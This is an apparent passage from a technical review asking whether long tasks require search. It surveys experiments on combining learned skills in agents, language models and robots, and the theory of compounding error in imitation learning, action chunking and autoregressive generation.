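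A network that compares outcomes should switch routes when the edited target becomes worth less than the other one. It should switch earlier if the researchers raise the other target's value. A network that takes whichever route connects first should take the same route despite the edits. One that has memorised good responses to particular combinations should do much worse on combinations missing from its training.

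The researchers should also remove the connections that let one route suppress another. If the network succeeds by comparing routes, its score should then fall sharply on levels with several plausible routes and barely change on levels with only one. If the score barely changed on either kind of level, the network would be comparing routes without needing to, and its success wouldn't support the claim that such tasks require search.

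## New combinations of familiar skills

The argument for search holds only if a learner that knows each skill still fails when the skills are combined in new ways. Researchers have tested this in simulated creatures, language models and robots.

### Twenty skills in chains of ten

An agent with 20 skills can form 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences of ten skills. A policy that learns each skill and when to switch between them has to learn only 20 skills and 400 ordered pairs. Doubling the length to 20 skills raises the number of possible sequences to about 10^26, but the policy still has the same skills and pairs to learn. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) therefore proposes that a model learn basic skills from simple tasks, then learn to combine them from a few examples of the larger task.

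A reactive policy can combine familiar skills in new ways if the skills don't interfere with each other and the state shows which one is due. Suppose a machine stamps ten boxes on a card, with 20 stamps to choose from, and a printed list gives the stamp for each box. The policy finds the first empty box, reads the matching line and uses that stamp. Once it has learned to use all 20 stamps, it can complete any of the about 10^13 possible lists, since no stamp affects a later one and the first empty box shows which line to read. It doesn't need to learn the 400 possible pairs of consecutive stamps, because the rule for moving on is the same after every stamp.

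Suppose a robot loads ten parcels into a narrow van with one door and delivers them to ten addresses in a fixed order. It can load any parcel and unload whichever is nearest the door. Only one of the 3,628,800 loading orders lets it make every delivery without moving other parcels out of the way. A robot that always loads the closest parcel will almost certainly get the order wrong, even though it carries out each skill perfectly.

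An early choice constrains later ones here, but the robot still doesn't have to search. If it can see the delivery list, it can follow a simple rule of loading the parcels in reverse order of delivery. Search becomes more useful if the van is wide enough to stack parcels of different sizes and weights. The order that suits the addresses might then put a heavy parcel on a fragile one, and the robot may have to compare several arrangements.

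The number of cases to learn depends on how far back these effects reach. If the right way to use a skill depends on the one before it, there are 400 cases. If it depends on the previous two, there are 8,000, and if it depends on all nine earlier skills in the chain, there are again 10^13. Hubinger and colleagues' model assumes that every combination needs its own policy, which is true only if all nine earlier skills matter and no rule covers the cases.

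Some skills also have to be used at the same time. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) gives the example of Pac-Man, where the player has to collect food while avoiding ghosts. An agent that alternates between the two may run into a ghost while collecting food, so it does better with a policy that combines both aims.

### Withholding one combination

To test an agent on a new combination, researchers must be sure it never met that combination in training. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) met this requirement in a small grid world. Zombies chase and hurt the agent, and angels wander and kill any zombie they touch. The agent can use a "killer block" once, either to kill a creature or to break through certain walls. The training tasks could include any two of these elements, but never all three.

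In the test, the agent starts among four zombies with one killer block nearby. One closed room contains angels and another contains a cow, which the agent is normally rewarded for killing. The best plan is to use the block to break open the angels' door, because the angels can then kill all the zombies, for a total reward of 8. If the agent uses the block on a zombie or the cow's door, it can no longer free the angels.

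The agent is a recurrent network with a separate model that predicts the results of its actions. Before acting, it performs a form of search by simulating three 30-step runs from the same starting point and remembering what happened in them. It then acts for 30 real steps.

Training rewarded only the last run. The team also kept generating new training tasks and selected those in which the agent did much better in its last run than in its first. This favoured tasks where thinking ahead was useful.

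The agent rarely opened the angels' door in the first imagined run of the test, but it did so more often in later runs. When the imagined runs used an exact copy of the environment, it opened the door in about 86% of the real runs. It opened the door less often when it relied on its own predictions, and its average reward stayed well below 8.

The team then changed the reward that the agent saw in its imagined runs when an angel killed a zombie. With the original reward of 2, the agent opened the door in 86% of real runs. This fell to 61% with a reward of 0 and to 25% with a reward of −4. The imagined runs therefore influenced what the agent did, although the remaining 25% suggests that habits from training did too.

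The experiment shows that an agent can use search to handle a new combination, but not that a reactive policy would fail. The team measured performance without thinking by using the agent's first imagined run. The agent received no reward during training for doing well in that run, and its performance there fell as training continued. A fairer test would compare the agent with a second one trained on the same tasks without imagined runs.

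The Obelisk Team warns that agents can solve some novel tasks without thinking. If a task only requires dealing with each element separately, the responses learned in training are enough. The team recommends checking whether thinking improves performance on a task before concluding that the task requires it.

### Earlier tests of language networks

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Recurrent networks scored over 99% when the test commands were a random sample of all commands. But when the training data included "jump" only on its own, the best network correctly translated only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice", even though it had been trained on "walk twice" and many similar commands.

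Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a different kind of training largely solved this problem. They trained a transformer on many small tasks. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the model had to work out how to combine them from a few examples. It then did about as well as people on new tasks of this kind and made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands. It still failed completely when the correct output was longer than any in its training data.

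Also in 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Its accuracy on logic puzzles also fell as the puzzles got larger. They argued that transformers often match pieces of a calculation to similar pieces in their training data, without learning the general procedure. Models that write out long reasoning now do such multiplications routinely, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

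In more recent research, Redhardt and colleagues showed that larger networks and more data can lead to success on untrained combinations if the training examples cover the parts well enough. A 2026 study by Chang and colleagues found that good coverage is not always sufficient. He, Li and colleagues (2026) cite both findings in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

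### Teaching language models to combine operations

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and 25 functions that change a string of letters. One function removes adjacent repeats, so "book" becomes "bok". Another adds a reversed copy to the end of the string, so "bok" becomes "bokkob". Applying the two functions to "book" in the opposite order gives "bokob".

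The model first learned each function separately under a meaningless name, such as func_16. Yuan and colleagues then trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on chains of functions that this second stage had not used. One copy learned by imitating its own correct answers, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

| Second stage of training | Chains of two functions | Chains of three functions |
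|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | About 5% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

On chains of four, accuracy was about 15% after reinforcement learning on chains, compared with 1% after reinforcement learning on single functions. On chains of three, the version trained on chains by reinforcement learning mostly followed the structure, and its mistakes were in applying individual functions. The other versions' mistakes usually came from ignoring part of the chain or getting its structure wrong.

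The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew basic arithmetic steps solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. This rose to 35% after reinforcement learning that included chains of string functions, but only to about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions.

Other experiments also show that practising skills separately is not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together.

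He and colleagues found the same with operations on lists and other data structures. For example, a model might receive the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Reinforcement learning on single operations gave Qwen3-4B, a smaller language model, little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on whole sequences improved its performance on these mixed sequences and kept or improved its accuracy on single operations.

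He and colleagues explain this with a limit on the chance of failing a whole task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, averaged over the training cases. C is the largest value, across all situations, of the average number of times a situation occurs in a full task divided by its share of the training cases.

Suppose ε is 0.1% and a task has ten steps. If the steps have the same mix of situations as the training cases, C is 10 and the chance of failure is at most 1%. But if one situation makes up 20% of the steps and only 0.1% of the training cases, C is at least 10 × 0.2 / 0.001, or 2,000. The upper limit on the chance of failure is over 100%, so it is uninformative. All the model's errors could be in that situation, which comes up about twice in every task.

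In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a result that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unfamiliar form of arithmetic, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The reinforcement learning helped a lot if the earlier training had included two-part problems, but otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model had learned the separate skills.

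The choice of practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model could already solve occasionally. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer problems, on which a model that had never combined the skills may have had almost no successes to learn from.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out that Yuan and colleagues' model may also have learned something about combining functions during its original training on text. To rule this out, they trained a small transformer from scratch on made-up rules for shortening strings. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They limited the length of the model's answers, so it could solve the harder problems only by taking shortcuts.

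Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". It discovered these shortcuts reliably only if its original training had included runs of consecutive simplifications. Training with the same proportion of simplifications but fewer such runs was not enough.

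Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty, all requiring shortcuts. Before, it had rarely solved any of them even with 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used one shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required. This resembles amortised planning, because the model does in one step what used to take several steps.

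### Choosing the beginning before the end

Countdown is closer to planning than the string and list tasks, because the player has to find the right operations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) left the pattern A/B + C out of a model's reinforcement learning, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The model still learned to use these patterns correctly. Before this training, it could produce them but rarely did so for the right puzzles.

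Some combinations were harder than others. To make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, a player can use

6 / (1 − 3/4).

The model has to write "6 divided by" before the more complicated part, which must equal one quarter. When the smallest model's answer had this shape, with one number divided by an expression containing the other three, it was right 61% of the time. It was right 77% of the time when the three-number expression came first and 88% when each side had two numbers. The largest model was right 80%, 83% and 91% of the time, respectively.

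Park and colleagues attribute the difference to models having to commit to the beginning of an answer before working out the rest. This supports the view that combinations are harder when an early choice constrains a later one. It doesn't show that the successful models avoided search, because they could write out some reasoning before answering and may have tried several possibilities in it.

### Robots and untrained combinations

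Vision-language-action models are general-purpose robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested one, SmolVLA, on picking up objects. During training, each object appeared in only three of five regions. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials when objects were in regions where it had seen them during training. It succeeded in none when they were in the other two regions, although it had learned to pick up other objects there. In these unfamiliar pairings of object and region, it no longer reliably moved towards the object named in the instruction.

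*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with sequences of skills. A policy might learn to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, but do poorly when instructed to put the yellow cube on the green plate. One cause is that the policy infers the task from the image and relies too little on the instruction.

Their training method, CRAFT, pairs recorded images with new instructions. Suppose the robot is reaching for the yellow cube and the new instruction changes only the plate. The recorded movement is still correct, so the policy can learn from it. If the new instruction names a different cube, CRAFT uses a recording of the robot picking up that cube to teach the policy which skill to perform. Compared with standard training, CRAFT improved success on new combinations for three models in two simulated tests, and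 it also helped on a real robot.

The method assumes that changing a later part of the task never changes the correct action now. This assumption is reasonable for coloured plates but not for fetching a bottle and then pouring from it.

*APT* (2026) compared two policies, π0.5 and APT, on putting items in a box and closing it, and on a pick-and-place task. Both policies succeeded in more than 80% of trials on each task. APT could also do the two tasks one after the other without separate instructions for each, but it sometimes moved on before finishing the first task or confused the target with something similar.

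These failures are evidence that robot policies don't always combine skills well, but they give little support to the argument for search. A robot that ignores the instruction needs to identify the right object, and one that moves on too early needs to recognise when a task is finished. Comparing possible futures might not help with either.

### What would count as composition without search

A model composes skills without search if it succeeds on a combination it wasn't trained on without comparing alternatives. Following a new chain of string functions or list operations meets this definition if the model just carries out the operations in order. But the instruction specifies each operation, so these tasks can't show whether a policy could have chosen the operations itself.

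A stronger test would give an agent a goal and let it choose among 20 skills. Researchers could withhold 100 of the 400 ordered pairs of skills from training while still having the agent practise every skill. About 92.5% of randomly chosen ten-skill chains would then include at least one withheld pair. The policy would have a fixed amount of computation for each action and could not write out alternatives.

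Researchers would compare this policy with one trained on all 400 pairs, and with a version that searches using the same total computation. If it did about as well as both, it would be combining skills without needing explicit search. Researchers could then use interventions like those on the Sokoban network to test whether it was comparing plans internally.

The tests should separate tasks in which the skills are independent from tasks in which an early choice limits later ones. Success on the independent tasks would show that the policy can reuse what it has learned. Success on the second kind would be stronger evidence against the argument for search, especially if no simple rule, such as loading the last parcel first, solved them.

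## How errors accumulate in imitated policies

A policy that chooses the right action in nearly every state can still fail at a long task, because it has to choose many times. This could be a separate argument for search, and it would apply even if a small, correct policy existed and training nearly found it.

In the simplest model, a policy succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The policy then completes a task of T steps with probability p^T.

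| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In this model, errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and the policy never recovers from one. Each of these assumptions greatly affects the success rate. If a policy errs at every step in 1% of its runs and never in the others, its average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of its runs succeed however long they are. If errors are independent but the policy recovers from nine out of ten of them, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%.

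Assuming a constant error rate can be too optimistic, since an early mistake may lead to states where further mistakes are more likely, which is called compounding error. The formula also applies to any way of choosing actions, so a planner that picks a ruinous action 1% of the time will complete 100 steps no more often than a reactive policy with the same error rate.

### One mistake and the steps after it

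Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's action in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this breaks the standard machine learning assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The policy's own actions affect which states it meets next, and those states may be unlike any in the recordings.

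Suppose a robot learns to walk 100 steps along a clifftop path by copying an expert who never leaves it. At each step, the robot has a 1% chance of stepping off the path, and once it has fallen it can't get back. On average, it will be off the path for 37 of the 100 steps. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be one. With an error rate of 0.1%, the robot is off the path for about 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the walk nearly quadruples the number of steps lost.

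Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on this cost. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy acts as the expert would, so it meets only the kinds of state that the expert meets.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is therefore at most the policy's error rate on the expert's states at that step. Over the whole run, these rates add up to εT.
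3. The first mistake can spoil that step and every later one, which costs at most T.

The extra cost is therefore at most εT × T:

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + εT².

With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 for a run of 100 steps and 1,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. The second limit is uninformative because no run of that length could exceed it.

The number of errors can grow this fast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen that applies to a program that must keep repeating a yes-or-no value by copying its own previous answer. Each copying error reverses the value, and later answers stay wrong until another error reverses it again. With a copying error rate of 1%, the program gets about 29 out of 100 answers wrong.

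### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

If the path runs beside a gentle slope instead of a cliff, an expert who stepped off it could get back in two steps. The recordings don't show how, because the expert never left the path. A robot that copies them may therefore do as badly on the slope as at the cliff.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

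1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The new policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each state the policy visited.
4. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier examples and trains another policy on the whole collection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test.

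In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions itself, so that a poor policy doesn't spend most of its time in irrelevant states.

The limit on the cost now depends on the error rate in the learner's own states. Let ε be that rate, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the expert performs the whole run, and then hand its steps to the policy one at a time, starting from the beginning. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step, so the total extra cost is at most

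u × ε × T.

On the slope, the robot loses at most three steps per mistake, one for the mistake and two for the return. With an error rate of 1%, it loses at most three steps out of 100. At the cliff, u can be as large as 100, so the limit is no better than the old one.

The guarantee also requires that a single policy can copy the expert well in all the states the algorithm has collected, and that an expert is available to answer. The number of rounds needed can grow roughly as uT. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, where the expert was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The Mario policy is another example of amortised planning.

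### When demonstrations alone are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning's performance need not depend on the horizon. For some years, the quadratic limit had suggested that the method was poorly suited to long tasks.

Errors can be measured by whole runs instead of single steps. If a policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of runs, the chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 200 demonstrations is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. The demonstrations will therefore almost certainly rule it out, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000. A policy that agrees with the expert for a whole run never reaches an unfamiliar state in that run, so it doesn't need to recover from one.

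Their theorem concerns policies trained with log loss, the usual training objective for language models. It adds up log(1/p) over all the recorded actions, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy falls short of the expert's reward by at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n.

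R is the largest total reward for a run, M is the number of policies the learner is choosing among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, there are 2^1,000 candidate policies, and δ is 5%. Then about 56,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 for a task of any length.

This is compatible with the quadratic limit, which holds the error rate per step fixed as tasks get longer. To keep the share of flawed runs at 5%, the error rate has to fall from about 0.05% per step in a 100-step task to 0.005% in a 1,000-step task. The same number of demonstrations can achieve this because longer demonstrations record more of the expert's actions.

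The result depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates. A person who demonstrates a task may use information that the robot's cameras don't record.
- The total reward must have a fixed maximum. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the limit grows in proportion to T.
- The policy must use the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step. If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, the limit grows by another factor of T.
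- The expert must be consistent. If it acts partly at random, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer runs did not make the imitator noticeably worse at controlling a simulated walker or playing the Atari game Beamrider, but they did make it worse at closing a string of brackets in the right order. Longer strings seem to need a more complex policy, and that complexity, rather than accumulated errors, probably caused the decline.

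Under the theorem's conditions, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches does not improve learning in general, though it can help with particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step, so a learner that can ask the expert needs to learn only the correction.

Sequence length matters again when the conditions fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies the case where none of the candidate policies matches the expert. It shows that when a policy is trained to predict the next word, the worst-case ratio of its error to the best candidate's error grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

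Mistakes in the demonstrations can be more damaging still. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that a fraction η of the expert's actions come from noise, and that the goal is to match the expert without the noise. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the number it needs in the worst case grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the number of steps. With η at 1%, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. This is because in the worst case one wrong action takes the whole demonstration off course, and only 0.004% of 1,000-step demonstrations contain no wrong action.

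If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert about its own states, the number of rounds grows at most as the square of the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with language models on arithmetic. A noisy teacher model gave feedback on a student model's answers, and when there was a lot of noise, this worked much better than copying the teacher's answers.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues count the runs in which the policy matches the expert exactly. This makes sense for moves in a game or words in a text, but not for steering angles or forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a policy can learn such actions to within a tiny error and still never get one exactly right. How well the policy performs then depends on whether these errors grow.

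A simplified version of one of their examples shows how errors can accumulate. Suppose a robot's distance from its course, x, becomes 1.1x + u at each step under one rule and −1.1x + u under another, where u is the robot's correction. The expert always stays exactly on course, so the demonstrations don't reveal which rule applies. If the policy makes a correction of k times x, the distance is multiplied at each step by k + 1.1 under the first rule and by k − 1.1 under the second. No value of k keeps the distance from growing under both rules. Even with the safest choice, k = 0, an error of one millimetre grows to about 14 metres in 100 steps.

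This robot drifts off course unless something corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem covers a more surprising case, in which disturbances die away both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. They construct two environments whose demonstrations look the same. Any simple policy that copies the demonstrations well is unstable in at least one of them. Over T steps, its worst-case error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error it could achieve on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

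A "simple" policy here responds smoothly to the current state, ignores earlier states, and adds either no randomness or the same kind in every state. More complicated policies can avoid the problem in this construction. When the environment is unstable without the expert's control, the factor becomes 2^T, or about a million after 20 steps, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid it in general.

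Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their stable construction. As training went on, behaviour cloning got better at predicting the expert's actions in new demonstrations but worse at performing the task. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the environment corrected their effects.

These results assume that the learner doesn't know how its actions affect the environment and that the demonstrations cover only a narrow range of states. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual course, behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth. A practical way to do this, described in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), is to add small random disturbances to the expert's movements in some of the demonstrations but record the action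 the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations, and nobody has to ask the expert about the learner's mistakes.

### Executing several actions before observing again

Zhang and colleagues prove that if disturbances die away by themselves, long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, and the remaining error doesn't depend on the horizon. The robot can't react until it has executed the whole chunk, which helps because a flawed policy can amplify a small deviation each time it reacts to it. During a chunk, the deviation has time to shrink. The chunks can be fairly short, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the policy predicts a chunk and then observes again after the first action.

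Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, analyse environments where deviations need not shrink. Suppose the robot is a distance d from where the expert would be. In their model, this can make each action wrong by up to d, which moves the robot up to d further away. If it observes at every step, its distance can double each time, and over T steps the error can grow by a factor of 2^T. If it observes only once every k steps, all k actions in a chunk can be wrong by d, so its distance grows by a factor of at most k + 1 per chunk. Over the whole run, the factor is

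(k + 1)^(T/k).

For 100 steps, it is about 10^30 without chunks, 3 × 10^10 with chunks of ten, and 2,601 with chunks of 50.

The same limit applies to a policy that chooses each action separately but bases it on what the robot saw k steps earlier. The older observation helps because fewer errors had accumulated by then. On 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 89% for policies that chose actions in chunks and 69% for ordinary one-step policies.

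Delay doesn't fully explain why chunks help. On a tool-hanging task, a policy with chunks succeeded in 75% of trials, while one with a fixed delay succeeded in only 52%. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a policy with chunks learns to predict the same action from observations of different ages, and that this works like combining several models. When they picked the delay at random at each step, the success rate rose to 72%.

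Chunks also help with habits that the current image doesn't reveal. People demonstrating how to open a drawer often pause after reaching the handle. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only that image has no way to determine how long the pause has lasted. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), long chunks work more because they handle this kind of behaviour than because they reduce compounding error. Compounding error had a large effect only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations.

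None of these benefits comes from search, since the policy produces only one sequence of actions at a time.

### Recovery and search

Compounding error arises when a policy reaches unfamiliar states and can't recover. More varied demonstrations, feedback on the policy's own mistakes, and practice by trial and error can all reduce it without search when the policy acts. Compounding error is therefore weak evidence that long tasks require search.

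An agent that searches with a learned model has a similar problem, because its predictions become less accurate the further ahead it looks. Suppose each predicted step adds an error of one millimetre and increases existing errors by 10%. The prediction will be wrong by about 16 millimetres after ten steps and 1.2 metres after 50. If the agent observes and plans again after every action, each plan starts from the true state, but the later steps of the plan remain unreliable. The Ms. Pac-Man agents described earlier did worse when they searched too much with their own predictions.

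The model can also be wrong in the states where the agent needs it. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives the example of a model helicopter whose designers fit a dynamics model to data from near the desired flight path. The controller they build with it then flies the helicopter into regions where the dynamics model is poor. The paper proposes a remedy that, like DAgger, takes into account the states the controller actually reaches.

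Search does have an advantage when a mistake leads to a state that no demonstration covered. If the robot slides down the slope and ends up behind a fence, a policy that has never seen the fence may do anything. A planner with an accurate map can look for a way around it. It only has to plan as far as the path, where the learned policy can take over, so even a very long task may need only a short search. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) describes a robot system of this kind. The system uses runs by both the expert and an imperfect policy to learn to predict the results of actions. It then searches for small corrections to that policy's actions.

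A planner can also give the policy a series of nearby goals, so that it never has to aim directly for a distant one. This works only if the policy is good at reaching nearby goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) used a perfect planner to test this and found that training on distant goals could make policies worse at reaching near ones. The effect was severe for behaviour cloning and milder for reinforcement learning.

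Knowing how actions change the state can help even without search at the time of acting, because the learner can use this knowledge to work out a better policy in advance. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that this can reduce the growth of the worst-case error over T steps from T² to T^1.5, a tenfold difference for 100 steps.

The case for search is strongest where a mistake is irreversible. DAgger can teach a robot to move away from the edge of a cliff, but the expert has no useful advice once the robot has fallen. A planner that predicts the fall can reject the step before the robot takes it. This requires a model that is accurate at the edge, and recordings of an expert who always kept to the middle of the path may not contain enough information to train one.

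## How errors accumulate in robots and language-model agents

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a language model that has written one wrong word is in much the same position as a robot that has fallen off a cliff and can't return to the path. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

### LeCun's drift argument

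In an interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun explains that every new token has some chance of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always e, errors are independent and the model never recovers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a formula from LeCun's slides for the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct, (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per token. The same formula applies to a policy that can't recover from a mistake, with steps in place of tokens. With an error rate of 0.1%, only about 0.005% of 10,000-token answers would be correct.

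LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His wider case resembles the argument for search. He says training covers a tiny share of possible prompts, so a model tuned to the common ones ends up as "a giant lookup table". It also uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. He proposes a system that would improve an internal draft of its answer, guided by a score, before turning it into text.

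The online discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* contains the main replies to LeCun's argument. One participant, who agreed with LeCun, compared the problem to behaviour cloning. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen is gone, it continues as if this were true, and its text becomes less and less like the chess books it learned from. The remedy would be to train the model on an enormous collection of its own mistakes with corrections, as in DAgger. Another participant answered that models already correct themselves. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

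The first participant also argued that if a model's choice of tokens differs slightly from people's, its text becomes exponentially less typical of human writing as it gets longer. With a difference of 0.01 per token on a natural logarithmic scale, a typical 1,000-token text from the model would be about 22,000 times less probable as human writing than a typical text by a person. The discussion's original author replied that the text only has to make sense, which doesn't require copying anyone perfectly. This seems right, since by the same measure, texts by two people with slightly different styles would also differ more as they got longer.

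Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats independence and the lack of recovery as empirical questions. Even a modest ability to recover changes the result. Suppose a model goes wrong on 0.1% of steps, and once it is wrong has a 5% chance of repairing the error at each step. In the long run, it is wrong for a share of the time equal to

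0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%.

It would then be correct at the end of a 10,000-step task about 98% of the time, as long as its repairs leave no lasting damage.

### Following a plan that somebody else supplies

An agent that fails at a long task may have chosen a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested only the second in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "river" stands for 40 and "chair" for −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 and then to 25. The words in each turn are the plan and the list contains all the knowledge needed, so the model has nothing to search for.

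The first experiments used one word per turn and models that answered immediately. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones already had the necessary knowledge.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake carried through the sums can't explain the decline. They considered two explanations: the growing text might be harder to process, or the models might make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones.

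To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. This decline almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, and using larger models did not fix this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is more mistakes.

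Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

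The effect of deleting the history is especially relevant to reactive policies. The current total and the next word are a complete state, so the model doesn't need the older answers. These models failed partly because the older answers were in their input and influenced their output, a problem that comparing possible futures would not address.

In a second test, Sinha and colleagues put all the words in a single turn and measured how many a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six. The table shows the results for four models that reasoned first, and the error rate each result would imply if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

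| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
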